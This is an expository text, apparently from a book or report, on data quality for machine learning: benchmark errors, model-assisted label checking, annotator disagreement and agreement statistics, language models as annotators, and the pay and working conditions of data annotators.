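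In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. For the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. In the rest, the question or the official answer was faulty, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

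After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the second figure covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. For this benchmark, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Removing such questions raises a score almost by definition, and faulty questions that the model passed even once could remain. The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, is more convincing. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader before and after.

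Audits need checking too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test in which researchers meant to change the format of multiple-choice questions to see whether models' answers changed. One program stored the new format in a field that another program never read, so on two benchmarks every supposedly altered question reached the models unchanged. This would have made the models look perfectly robust to format changes.

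### What practitioners do about it

To learn how companies check data, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. The other seven worked in telecoms, industrial automation and data services, or on large general-purpose models.

Several already used models to judge data. One engineer worked with lidar, a laser scanner that records a car's surroundings as a cloud of points. Annotators mark the lanes in these clouds. Automatic checks miss misplaced markings because their format is correct, and there are too many markings for people to inspect. The team therefore trained a model on the annotations and ran it over all the data. When its output differed unusually strongly from an annotation, they suspected the annotation and had it redone before the next round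 of training. This method resembles confident learning but without its thresholds.

Gopinath and colleagues call the practice of using a model to check annotations circular. The model learned from annotations of the same kind, so it can inherit their faults. If annotators always place lane markings slightly too far left on wet roads, the model will do the same, and the check will miss the error. The problem is worse when the checking model's training data also came from a model, a situation one participant described as "an infinite loop of models training on their own data". Participants wanted people to stay involved, though they had turned to models because people couldn't keep up.

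Participants also cared whether data had been observed or generated, which Gopinath and colleagues call authenticity. One explained that when a model generates new examples from a few real ones, they cluster around the originals. In the comments project, the team might have 20 real insults disguised as compliments and ask a language model for 2,000 more. The dataset would look much richer, but it might cover the boundary between disguised insults and sincere compliments almost as poorly as before. Another participant considered AI-generated text "silver data" at best.

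Other participants preferred generated data for some tasks. One trusted artificial scenes more than outdoor measurements for judging distance, because the measurements were unreliable and the distances in an artificial scene are exact. Another used artificial scenarios to cover events too rare to record. This suggests that generated data are safest where their makers already know the right answer, as with the geometry of a scene, and riskiest where the team lacks the knowledge it wants from the data. One participant also applied different standards to training and validation data.

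Real data can also have gaps. A product owner who worked with crash records said that a team could study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood them, but the most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment. The team would therefore lack the "10% most important crashes", which by this participant's account included 95% of the fatal accidents. Even if every record were accurate and complete, the dataset would have poor fidelity for anyone trying to prevent deaths, and collecting more data with the same equipment would not help.

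When a system misbehaves, engineers want to trace the behaviour to the data that caused it. Older self-driving systems had separate parts for perception, planning and control, so engineers could look for the faulty part. In newer ones, a single model may turn camera images into driving commands. One participant called this the "pixel to torque" problem, because the image, the training data or the model itself might have caused a wrong turn. A model might learn to associate red lights with moving forward, or pick up a bias towards one direction from an unbalanced mix of regions in its data. With no record of the model's reasoning, engineers have to experiment, for example by comparing two versions of a system. Tracing is harder when different teams own the sources, the models and the checks, and nobody is responsible for the links between them.

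Three participants discussed AI agents' memory, the notes that agents save and act on later. One described a coding agent that behaved strangely until somebody cleared its memory. An error like this isn't in any dataset the company would normally test. Others wanted proof, before training on any data, that they could lawfully use it.

Gopinath and colleagues propose lifecycle assurance, in which every set of data comes with evidence for the particular claim it supports. Evidence that the comments are good enough to train a model would not show that they are good enough to certify it. This applies fitness for use at each stage and is a useful idea, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves results. For their study, the researchers recruited participants partly through their networks and referrals, and the first author did all the coding. The 16 interviews show that experienced teams in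 safety-critical work have these problems, but not how common the problems are.

### When models should check data

Circularity is a real weakness, but models and people often make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on difficult ImageNet images, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. They conclude that people and models together do better than either alone. An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath provides stronger evidence. It led Epoch AI to correct or remove 147 problems that had been written and checked by mathematicians rather than rushed crowd workers.

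Models also save a great deal of labour. Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 that confident learning often cut the number of examples people had to check by as much as 90%. Without models, the largest datasets would realistically go unchecked.

But a model that finds many label errors can still miss most of them. Guo compared two models' judgments of the labels in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, with those of a person who labelled images from the set without seeing the original labels. The person's answers implied that 10% of the labels were wrong, while the models found errors in only 4%. If the platform had relied on those models to certify a dataset, it would have reported less than half the true error rate.

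The platform should therefore use models to find errors and people to estimate how many remain. Suppose a model flags 500 of the 20,000 comments and a moderator corrects 250 of them. She then labels 150 random comments from the other 19,500 without seeing the annotators' labels or the model's predictions. If she finds no errors, the 95% upper bound for the unflagged comments is again about 2%, or roughly 385 wrong labels. The team can also test the moderator by including some comments it has deliberately mislabeled. If she catches only 80 of 100 such errors, and real errors are about as easy to spot, the bound rises to about 2.5%.

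## When annotators disagree

A moderator who checks 150 labels for errors has to know the right label for each comment, but some comments may not have one. In the hypothetical vote counts for the comments project, the annotators split three to two on 2,500 of the 20,000 comments. More careful work would remove some but not all of those splits.

### Four causes of a split vote

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: annotators misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the instructions are ambiguous, or annotators have different values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) also includes items that anyone would find hard to judge. In the comments project, the causes might look like this.

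| Cause | Comment | Why the votes differ | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | "I know which school your kids go to." | Two annotators were clicking too fast to notice the threat | Checks on annotators' work |
| Unclear instructions | "He called me a worthless cow. Please ban him." | The guidelines don't mention quoted insults | A new rule |
| Ambiguous item | "You're dead on Saturday." | It could be a threat, or a joke between football rivals | The rest of the conversation |
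| Difference of view | "Anyone who votes for them is too stupid to be allowed out." | Everyone understands it, but some annotators consider it abuse and others rough politics | A decision about whose view the label should represent |

A simple way to detect carelessness is to ask the same annotator again some weeks later. Annotators will usually change an answer that was a slip and repeat one that reflects a settled opinion. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset with this kind of second round. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs of sentences, and had explained their answers. Two months later they reviewed all the answers, including their own, without knowing who had given which.

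The odds that an annotator's answer differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on clear ones. But the odds that annotators would later reject their own answers were about a third lower on the ambiguous pairs, which is hard to explain if they had been guessing. However, the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs partly from the annotations, so these figures are less independent than they look.

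Having an annotator label the same item twice doesn't show whether her answer reflects an opinion or a consistent misunderstanding. If she thinks she should judge the whole thread instead of the single comment, she will give the same wrong answer both times. Unclear instructions can also hide a difference of opinion. For example, if a platform adds a rule on whether people may use a slur about their own group, it fills a gap in its guidelines but also takes a side in a dispute.

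### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments.

| | Second annotator: abusive | Second annotator: not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: abusive | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| First annotator: not abusive | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 comments, which sounds good. But most comments are harmless, so two people who handed out labels at random, in these proportions, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

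κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The probability that both annotators would say "abusive" by chance is 0.18 × 0.17, or about 0.03, and the probability that both would say "not abusive" is 0.82 × 0.83, or about 0.68, so p_e is about 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so these annotators were roughly halfway between the two. They agreed on only 10 of the 25 comments that at least one of them called abusive.

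Kappa also depends on how common abuse is. If the annotators had agreed on 42 abusive and 43 harmless comments, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85% of comments, but kappa would be 0.70. A team that adds abusive comments to its sample may therefore raise its kappa without improving the annotators' judgment.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people label texts for 14 political science tasks. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The annotators agreed more than 85% of the time on each of these, but alpha was below 0.45. Scores are also often low when the subject is a matter of opinion. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online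 comments, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset.

None of these statistics shows why annotators disagree. A kappa of 0.48 could result from one annotator not paying attention or from two careful annotators who disagree about political insults.

### What majority voting discards

Suppose 60% of the people a contractor might hire would call a certain comment abusive. The majority of a random panel of five will label it "abusive" about 68% of the time, and two such panels will give it different labels 43% of the time. The merged label depends a good deal on who was on the panel, but in the finished dataset it looks the same as a label that all five annotators agreed on.

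Across the comments project, majority voting discards 8,100 of the 100,000 votes. Of these, 5,000 come from comments with a three-to-two split, where they make up 40% of the votes. Discarding the losing votes would be sensible if they were random slips, but the same people may lose every time. Suppose one potential annotator in five knows that a certain word is a slur against her community. Only about 6% of random five-person panels would have a majority who know this, and a third would have nobody who does. A model trained on the dataset would then learn that the word is harmless, even though agreement among the annotators would be high.

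### Does disagreement rule out engineering?

A sceptic could turn the earlier objection, that data often have no specification, into a full argument:

1. Engineers verify a product by comparing it with a specification.
2. Some concepts, such as abuse, have no specification that everyone accepts.
3. Nobody can verify labels for a concept without an accepted specification.
4. So labelling abuse can't be engineering.

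Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research published between 2020 and 2025, go further. They write that the idea of ground truth rests on a "positivistic fallacy" because it treats human disagreement as technical noise.

Engineers do need a specification, but not everyone has to like it. Drivers disagree about how fast it is safe to go past a school, but once the council has set a limit of 30 kilometres an hour, anyone with a radar gun can check whether a car broke it.

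A platform can write its own definition of abuse, even though society has not agreed on one. In 2021 a whistleblower shared guidelines of about 300 pages that Facebook had given its moderators. Such a document defines "abusive", even if people object to what it says.

The argument therefore depends on whether people can apply somebody else's definition consistently, which experiments can test. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

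| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators mostly put their own opinions aside when given detailed guidelines. A short definition made no detectable difference, so a team that gives its annotators only a paragraph on abuse is probably collecting their opinions unintentionally.

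Nakamura and colleagues report a similar result. For the task of judging whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics, they replaced thin instructions with clearer definitions, rules on what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three annotators, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who had written the new rules and already seen the texts, so other annotators might have improved less. But several language models, which had no such advantage, also improved, reaching between 0.54 and 0.64.

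### One rule or many opinions

Röttger and colleagues conclude that dataset creators should choose between two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the team writes down one view and asks annotators to apply it regardless of their own opinions. In descriptive annotation, the team asks annotators for their own views and records how these vary. A company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people perceive hate needs descriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation.

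The choice between prescriptive and descriptive annotation determines what a split vote means. In a prescriptive project, somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the team should find out which. In a descriptive project, the split may be what the team wanted to record, and low agreement is no sign of bad work. Röttger and colleagues complain that most teams never choose, so their datasets neither apply one view consistently nor represent a range of views in a way anyone could interpret.

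The comments project should be prescriptive. The team is labeling comments for a moderators' queue and can write rules that serve that purpose. If annotators disagree about a quoted insult, the team can decide whether moderators want to see quoted insults and add the answer to the guidelines.

High agreement can be misleading, though. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that ever more precise guidelines end up "perfuming the agreement scores" because they force annotators into choices they don't believe. One official rulebook told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Annotators who followed it would all wrongly record Monica Lewinsky as being in Washington, based on a sentence about her going elsewhere to escape the chaos there.

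This is a good objection to bad rules. Aroyo and Welty go further and conclude that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative", but their own example counts against this. The rule about places is objectionable because Lewinsky had left Washington, regardless of what the annotators agreed to write down. A prescriptive team should draw the narrower lesson that it needs to test its guidelines against their purpose.

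Röttger and colleagues also acknowledge that guidelines will have gaps where annotators must use their own judgment, and that annotators' prejudices may persist even where a rule exists. They warn that the team may write its single view into the guidelines without consulting the people most affected by abuse.

### Keeping all the votes

A team can also verify descriptive labels if it treats them as survey results. If 60% of annotators find an item abusive, the team can check that figure by asking a second group, even though it can't check whether the annotators' opinions are right. Two experiments suggest that such figures are often stable.

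Aroyo and Welty asked online workers which medical relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two terms. The spread of answers changed little once 15 to 20 workers had labeled a sentence, even when the number rose to 50. Medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. Where they did agree, the workers' most popular answer matched theirs 95% of the time.

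In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement is just noise. They collected 50 ratings for each of 500 pairs of sentences. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and four of the pairs, they had an average of 39 ratings for each remaining pair.

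If raters were aiming at one true answer and missing by random amounts, their ratings should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one curve to some of the ratings for each pair, then fitted a model that could use several curves, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For about 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In a further test of whether more context would reduce disagreement, ratings varied more when people saw a whole paragraph than when they saw a sentence or a single word, though longer texts are also more tiring to read.

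The result is evidence that not all disagreement is noise. But most of the pairs showed a single cluster, which is equally evidence against the view that every label is a matter of perspective.

A team that keeps every annotator's vote can train and test models on the share of votes each label received. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment abusive. One model gives it a 90% probability of being abusive, and another gives it 55%. Both are correct when scored against the majority label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared tasks on learning from disagreement that instead measure how far each prediction is from the annotators' votes, for example by adding up the differences for each label. The first model is off by 0.3 on each label, for a total of 0.6, and the second is off by 0.05 on each, for a total of 0.1.

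Teams can also use the votes to report ranges that reflect ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a result twice, counting every ambiguous text as negative and then as positive. If the comments team treats its 2,500 three-to-two splits as ambiguous, between 1,000 and 3,500 of its comments (5% to 17.5%) are abusive. Majority voting would give a single figure of 10%. Split votes are only a rough guide to ambiguity, and Nakamura and colleagues want someone to read a random sample of the texts and judge whether both labels are defensible.

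Five votes can show that a comment is contested, but not by how much. A three-to-two vote for "abusive" is compatible with between about 15% and 95% of potential annotators finding the comment abusive. The platform could sort its queue by the share of "abusive" votes, but it would still need a cut-off for deleting comments.

### Choosing the annotators

If labels represent people's opinions, the team has to decide whose opinions to collect. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that had women journalists label harassment aimed at them, because their judgment was what mattered. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the most ambitious attempt to sample annotators deliberately, a dataset about chatbot safety.

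The smaller of its two parts has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. Every rater judged every conversation, answering 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. The team then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. That left 104 ratings per conversation. Across all conversations, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

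A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% it was the other way round. A developer who used the expert labels would therefore build a much stricter chatbot than one who used the crowd's. The two groups would probably disagree less on ordinary conversations, since the team had chosen provocative ones.

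Oesterling and colleagues later used DICES to examine why raters voted as they did. For each rater, they trained a small model that predicts "unsafe" from simple rules about what a conversation contains, and compared its rules with those of a model trained on the expert labels. Some raters judged what the user had said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject when it should have objected, a case the safety policy did not settle.

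Groups of raters also differed from each other. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. For most of the groups, there were rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but most raters overall called safe.

So a dataset built to record diverse opinions also records some plain misreadings. Oesterling and colleagues appear to have used all 123 raters, so some of the misreadings may come from the 19 whom the DICES team had removed. Aroyo and colleagues say they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and poor task design. Their filter may also have removed one or two honest raters, since someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe would have given every conversation the same rating.

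Demographic groups are a crude stand-in for opinions, and the DICES team found that some characteristics mattered more than others. But a team can at least report who its annotators were, as *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* does in its description of DICES.

The main obstacle is the cost of collecting enough ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters per item give reliable comparisons between models. By one measure, the best number for DICES was 40 when the analysis ignored individual raters' habits and 100 when it included them. For a dataset of toxic comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20. Forty votes on each of the platform's 20,000 comments would mean 800,000 judgments, eight times as many as it ordered. Forty votes on 500 randomly chosen comments would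 take 20,000. The platform could label everything by its own rules and run a separate survey of this size to learn where its users disagree with those rules.

### Language models as annotators

Language models don't get bored, and they can process 300 pages of guidelines before every comment. Their labels can also match people's fairly well. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label the texts from their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the three people agreed most, alpha among the people averaged 0.61, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the weakest model. On the other seven tasks, alpha among the people was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the three people much less than the models did.

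The models also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that divided people. On the tasks with higher agreement, two models picked at random would differ about 7.5% of the time when the people were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. This makes models useful for finding gaps in guidelines. Before paying for any labels, a team could run several models on draft guidelines and have people read the comments that the models label differently.

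Matching these three people does not show that models can stand in for the public or represent the range of views among a platform's users. The three were doctoral students at Harvard without training for these particular tasks, most of which asked what a text was about.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models predict what share of annotators would choose a label in tasks on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason by rewarding verifiably correct answers. The reasoning models came closer to the true shares in 62% of comparisons on random samples, where people mostly agreed, but in only 18% on contested items, such as those with three-to-two votes. Training on problems with one right answer may lead a model to treat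 every problem as having one. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites similar evidence from this year, a study in which models' disagreements only partly matched people's.

Asking a model to play different people doesn't reliably fix this. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to make models imitate individual experts using their writing and dissertations, but the imitations gave nearly the same answers. Models from different companies varied more, but that variety comes from how the companies trained them, and no one chose it to represent anybody. The choice of model still matters a lot. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models judge whether chatbot answers about drugs and weapons were safe, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers.

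Models can therefore take over much of the work in a prescriptive project, where the platform has chosen a view and wants it applied consistently. They would largely remove carelessness and help expose unclear rules. In a descriptive project, they mostly replace many views with one. If the contractor replaced its five annotators with five runs of the same model, many of the 2,500 split comments would probably get unanimous votes. Kappa would rise, but the platform would no longer know which comments its users are likely to argue about.

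## The people who do data work, and their incentives

Writing down the reason for a threshold takes a minute, and a moderator can re-check 150 labels in an afternoon. Many people who know how to take such steps still skip them, often because taking them would use somebody's time or money, or hurt somebody's standing.

### Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners who applied machine learning in areas such as cancer diagnosis, loans and landslides. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the United States, and 14 on countries in East and West Africa. Although they generally knew that good data mattered, 49 of them (92%) had experienced at least one "data cascade", and 24 reported two or more in a single project.

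Sambasivan and colleagues define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which build up technical debt. Technical debt is the extra work a team faces later because it cut a corner earlier. A fault enters the data, other people build on it, and by the time anybody notices, it is hard to fix. Some cascades went unnoticed for two or three years.

A team in India wanted to predict where poachers would strike, but the engineers didn't know enough about poaching to see what was missing from their data. After they deployed a model, the patrollers who received its predictions told them the locations were wrong. The engineers had to work with the patrollers to learn that most poaching attacks had never been in the data. The patrols were already short of people, so following the model's predictions could have concentrated them in a few areas and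 left poachers free to work elsewhere. Test data taken from the same records would have lacked the same attacks.

The interviews pointed to four main causes, and some practitioners had met several of them.

| Cause | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world is messier than the training data | 54.7% | Slight movements of roadside cameras stopped a system from detecting traffic violations |
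| Engineers know too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model learned from insurers' past decisions on claims, 10–15% of which were wrong |
| People have conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Data collectors forgot to reset a GPS app, which recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations document data poorly for each other | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format |

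The 92% figure comes from practitioners' own accounts, and the definition of a cascade covers anything from wasted effort to harm, so the figure doesn't mean that 92% of projects fail. The researchers also found participants partly through personal contacts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how cascades happen than of how often they happen.

What people get credit for explains much of this. Practitioners said papers about new models brought citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to measure and so hard to reward. Their courses had used small, clean datasets, but 74% of the practitioners later had to collect data from scratch. Clients expected impressive results and didn't want to pay for careful labelling.

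The people who collected the data often had even less reason to take care. Engineers commonly gave the task to nurses, farmers or patrollers who already had full-time work. In one Indian project, doctors cut 25–30% of their recordings so short that nobody could use them. A community health worker told one founder that she had once collected good data, but her salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month whatever she did. Some field workers made data up. Paying more did not always help, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data.

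### Datasets that nobody owns

We might expect people who make datasets for a living, or for their reputation, to do better data work than other people. For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 creators of well-known datasets in the summer of 2022. Most worked at universities or nonprofit organisations. Employees of private companies were generally reluctant to talk, so we can learn less from the interviews about datasets that companies keep private.

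Dataset creators were under constant pressure to make their datasets bigger. Even the engineer who runs Common Crawl's web crawler heard complaints that the crawl wasn't big or complete enough. Size was also supposed to make up for poor quality, on the theory that enough good examples would outweigh the bad ones. But a creator of C4, a filtered collection of web text, said that a dataset eventually becomes too large to audit by hand. Creators of such datasets rarely looked at what they had collected, and tended to save improvements for the next version while people kept using the old one.

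They were also short of money, computing power and staff. One team recording people assembling IKEA furniture for a dataset wanted equal numbers of men and women, but it ended up with more men. It was too short of time and money to discard any recordings, so it released the unbalanced dataset.

These shortages led to shortcuts. To remove pornography from C4, its creators used a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. They left the list unchanged to avoid applying their own beliefs about what was bad, but this meant applying the beliefs of whoever wrote it. The filter disproportionately removed health information for gay and transgender people and text in minority dialects of English. One of the creators later called it "very poor and boneheaded". The engineer who wrote the swear-word list for the comments project is at least aware that she chose what to include.

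Creators also used other people's approval as a shortcut. One team didn't check existing datasets for bias because journals or conferences had already published them. Another creator said that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. If this is common, authors have a good reason to leave their datasheets vague.

When Orr and Crawford asked dataset creators who was responsible for a dataset, they mostly pointed to lawyers or users. C4 came from a project with nine members, one of whom recalled that "none of us was the dataset person". Google's lawyers wouldn't let the team publish C4, but allowed it to publish instructions for making the dataset. Common Crawl's engineer said there was no practical way to enforce the terms of use. Some creators accepted personal responsibility but doubted that they could control what happened after release.

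To solve that problem, the team needed someone whose job was to improve the dataset, with enough time and the authority to delay the release, which a datasheet wouldn't have provided.

### What annotators are allowed to decide

Annotators, by contrast, look at every item but have little say in what the labels mean. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three online work platforms in Venezuela and a contractor in Buenos Aires that they call Alamo. They read 210 sets of instructions and carried out 55 interviews with annotators, managers and clients.

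The clients decided, through their instructions, which interpretations counted as correct. In one task, Latin American workers had to sort faces into racial groups that made sense mainly in the United States. A worker who labelled hate speech said the client wouldn't count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, whatever a Latino might think, and would mark a different answer as wrong. In another task, the researchers came across a plainly antisemitic image of a kind that workers were instructed not to class as racist. An engineer at a German company defined noise in data as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

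A client is entitled to choose a definition, as the platform does in the comments project. Miceli and Posada found a more serious problem. Workers on the Venezuelan platforms couldn't send feedback to clients, so mistakes in the instructions could go unchallenged. Workers who gave unwanted answers could lose their pay or their access to the work. One set of instructions included a warning that people who provided "low quality responses will be banned and not paid".

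In the comments project, an annotator asked whether sarcastic compliments were abusive, which exposed a gap in the guidelines. On one of these platforms, she would probably have guessed what the client wanted instead of asking. The dataset might then have looked more consistent, since nobody would have changed the rule after 9,000 comments.

### Pay, contracts and secrecy

Annotators obey partly because they can't afford to lose the work. The Venezuelan workers earned between $15 and $60 a week, averaging about $20. The national minimum wage in March 2021 was reportedly about $1 a month, so the platforms paid far better than many local jobs. One woman with diabetes bought insulin with her earnings and feared losing her only income. The platforms also held back payment until a worker had earned between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money.

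Alamo's annotators organised and won regular salaries. Alamo paid them the legal minimum, worth roughly $1.50 to $1.70 an hour in 2019, which left them below the poverty line. Those whom Miceli and Posada interviewed were still satisfied, because their earlier jobs had been worse. We therefore can't infer from low pay alone whether a worker feels exploited or does careless work. Whether she will report a problem depends more directly on whether someone can cut off her income without a hearing.

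Long contracting chains make reporting even harder. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a project to detect people falling into a harbour. A Nordic university hired a Bulgarian contractor, called Action Data in the study. Action Data passed the work to a partner organisation in Syria, whose annotators marked people in thermal videos. The university and Action Data did most of the price negotiation, the Syrian managers had a smaller part, and the annotators had none.

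Managers then divided the payment equally among the annotators, regardless of how much each had done. The annotators couldn't influence how many people shared it. If a project paid €600, for example, a team of six would earn €100 each, and adding four people would cut that to €60. A client could also lower the annotators' hourly earnings, perhaps unknowingly, by asking for more precise outlines at the same price.

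Secrecy stops annotators from finding out what their work is for. One of Alamo's clients wanted software that could spot forged identity cards, and workers had to photograph their own cards and those of relatives, then alter the pictures. A manager had to persuade uneasy workers that nobody would misuse the cards, but couldn't fully explain the client's plan because of a non-disclosure agreement. Platform workers also signed agreements in English that many of them couldn't fully read.

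By 2026, AI developers were also hiring specialists, such as the professionals who helped OpenAI create examples of office work. An accountant with another job can turn down a bad task more easily than somebody who needs the pay for insulin, so threats should have less effect on her. But she still works through a contractor, and she may know no more than other annotators about how the developer will use her answers.

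### Documents made with annotators

Miceli and colleagues spent two and a half years working with two companies, Alamo and Action Data, on records that would also be useful to annotators. They held 33 interviews and five workshops, and both companies changed their practices during that time.

Alamo had mainly been documenting its workers' errors, which its quality department turned into a scoreboard visible to the whole company. After the researchers criticised this, Alamo created wikis that explained each project's purpose, tools and lessons. The idea was sensible, but clients began to ask for more and more documentation, and Alamo's staff did most of the extra work. One team leader no longer knew whom she was documenting for. Some annotators didn't know they could read the wikis, and others couldn't get access because the clients wanted confidentiality.

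Action Data's forms recorded what the client had ordered, so that the client couldn't add requirements later and blame the company. This protected the company and might indirectly have protected the annotators, but the forms were in English, which most of the Syrian annotators didn't read.

In one workshop, the Nordic researchers who had ordered the harbour videos pretended to be annotators and listed the questions they would need answered about the classes to label, unusual cases and the required precision. The real annotators added questions the clients had missed, about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people shown or distress the people labelling it.

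Annotators at both companies wanted broadly the same things recorded: who the client was, where the data came from, what product it would be used for, how the instructions had changed, and what the team had learned by the end. They also wanted their own comments to reach the client. Most of this would also help people who later use the dataset. A dated list of changes to the guidelines would help an engineer reusing the 20,000 comments as much as an annotator who joined halfway through.

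A datasheet should include how annotators were paid. If they earned the same for an easy comment as for a hard one, engineers should expect less careful labels on the hard ones.

### Recording people without exposing them

Documentation can also harm annotators. A record of their ages, languages and regions helps later users judge the labels, but the contractor could use the same record to identify an annotator who keeps disagreeing with the client. If the dataset is about political insults, the record might also reveal her politics.

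Removing an annotator's name may not be enough to keep her anonymous. Suppose a contractor has 40 annotators, and only one is over 60 and speaks Welsh. If the platform publishes ages and languages beside each answer, her colleagues can pick out all of hers. The risk grows when annotators live in the same town or under a government that punishes certain opinions.

The Syrian annotators had already faced a version of this problem because their software forced them to share accounts. They tracked how many annotations each person had completed in a shared spreadsheet, where everyone could see and even change everyone else's figures. One participant defended this as a matter of trust, but others said trust was no substitute for proper tools. They wanted documentation to state how much workers were paid but keep each person's earnings private.

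Participants at both companies also wanted a history of updates that named who made each one. This suggests that the comments project's record should name people who make decisions about the dataset, such as the manager who ruled on sarcasm, and use random codes for people who cast votes. The published version could give ages in broad bands and leave out any group with only a few members. The contractor could hold the key that links codes to names, under an agreement that lets it use the key to pay people and correct errors but not to punish unusual opinions.

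Under that rule, broad bands may hide the small group whose knowledge matters, such as the only annotators who recognise a particular slur. The team could ask those annotators whether they are willing to be described more fully, but people who fear losing their jobs can't refuse freely. Publishing a summary of the group's views is safer than publishing each member's votes.

### Piece rates and chatbots

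Paying by the item gives annotators a reason to hurry. Suppose the contractor pays one cent per comment. An annotator who spends ten seconds on each earns $3.60 an hour, and one who spends twenty seconds earns $1.80. The faster annotator loses 30 cents if she stops for five minutes to read a new rule, and she loses nothing by ignoring it unless somebody catches her mistakes.

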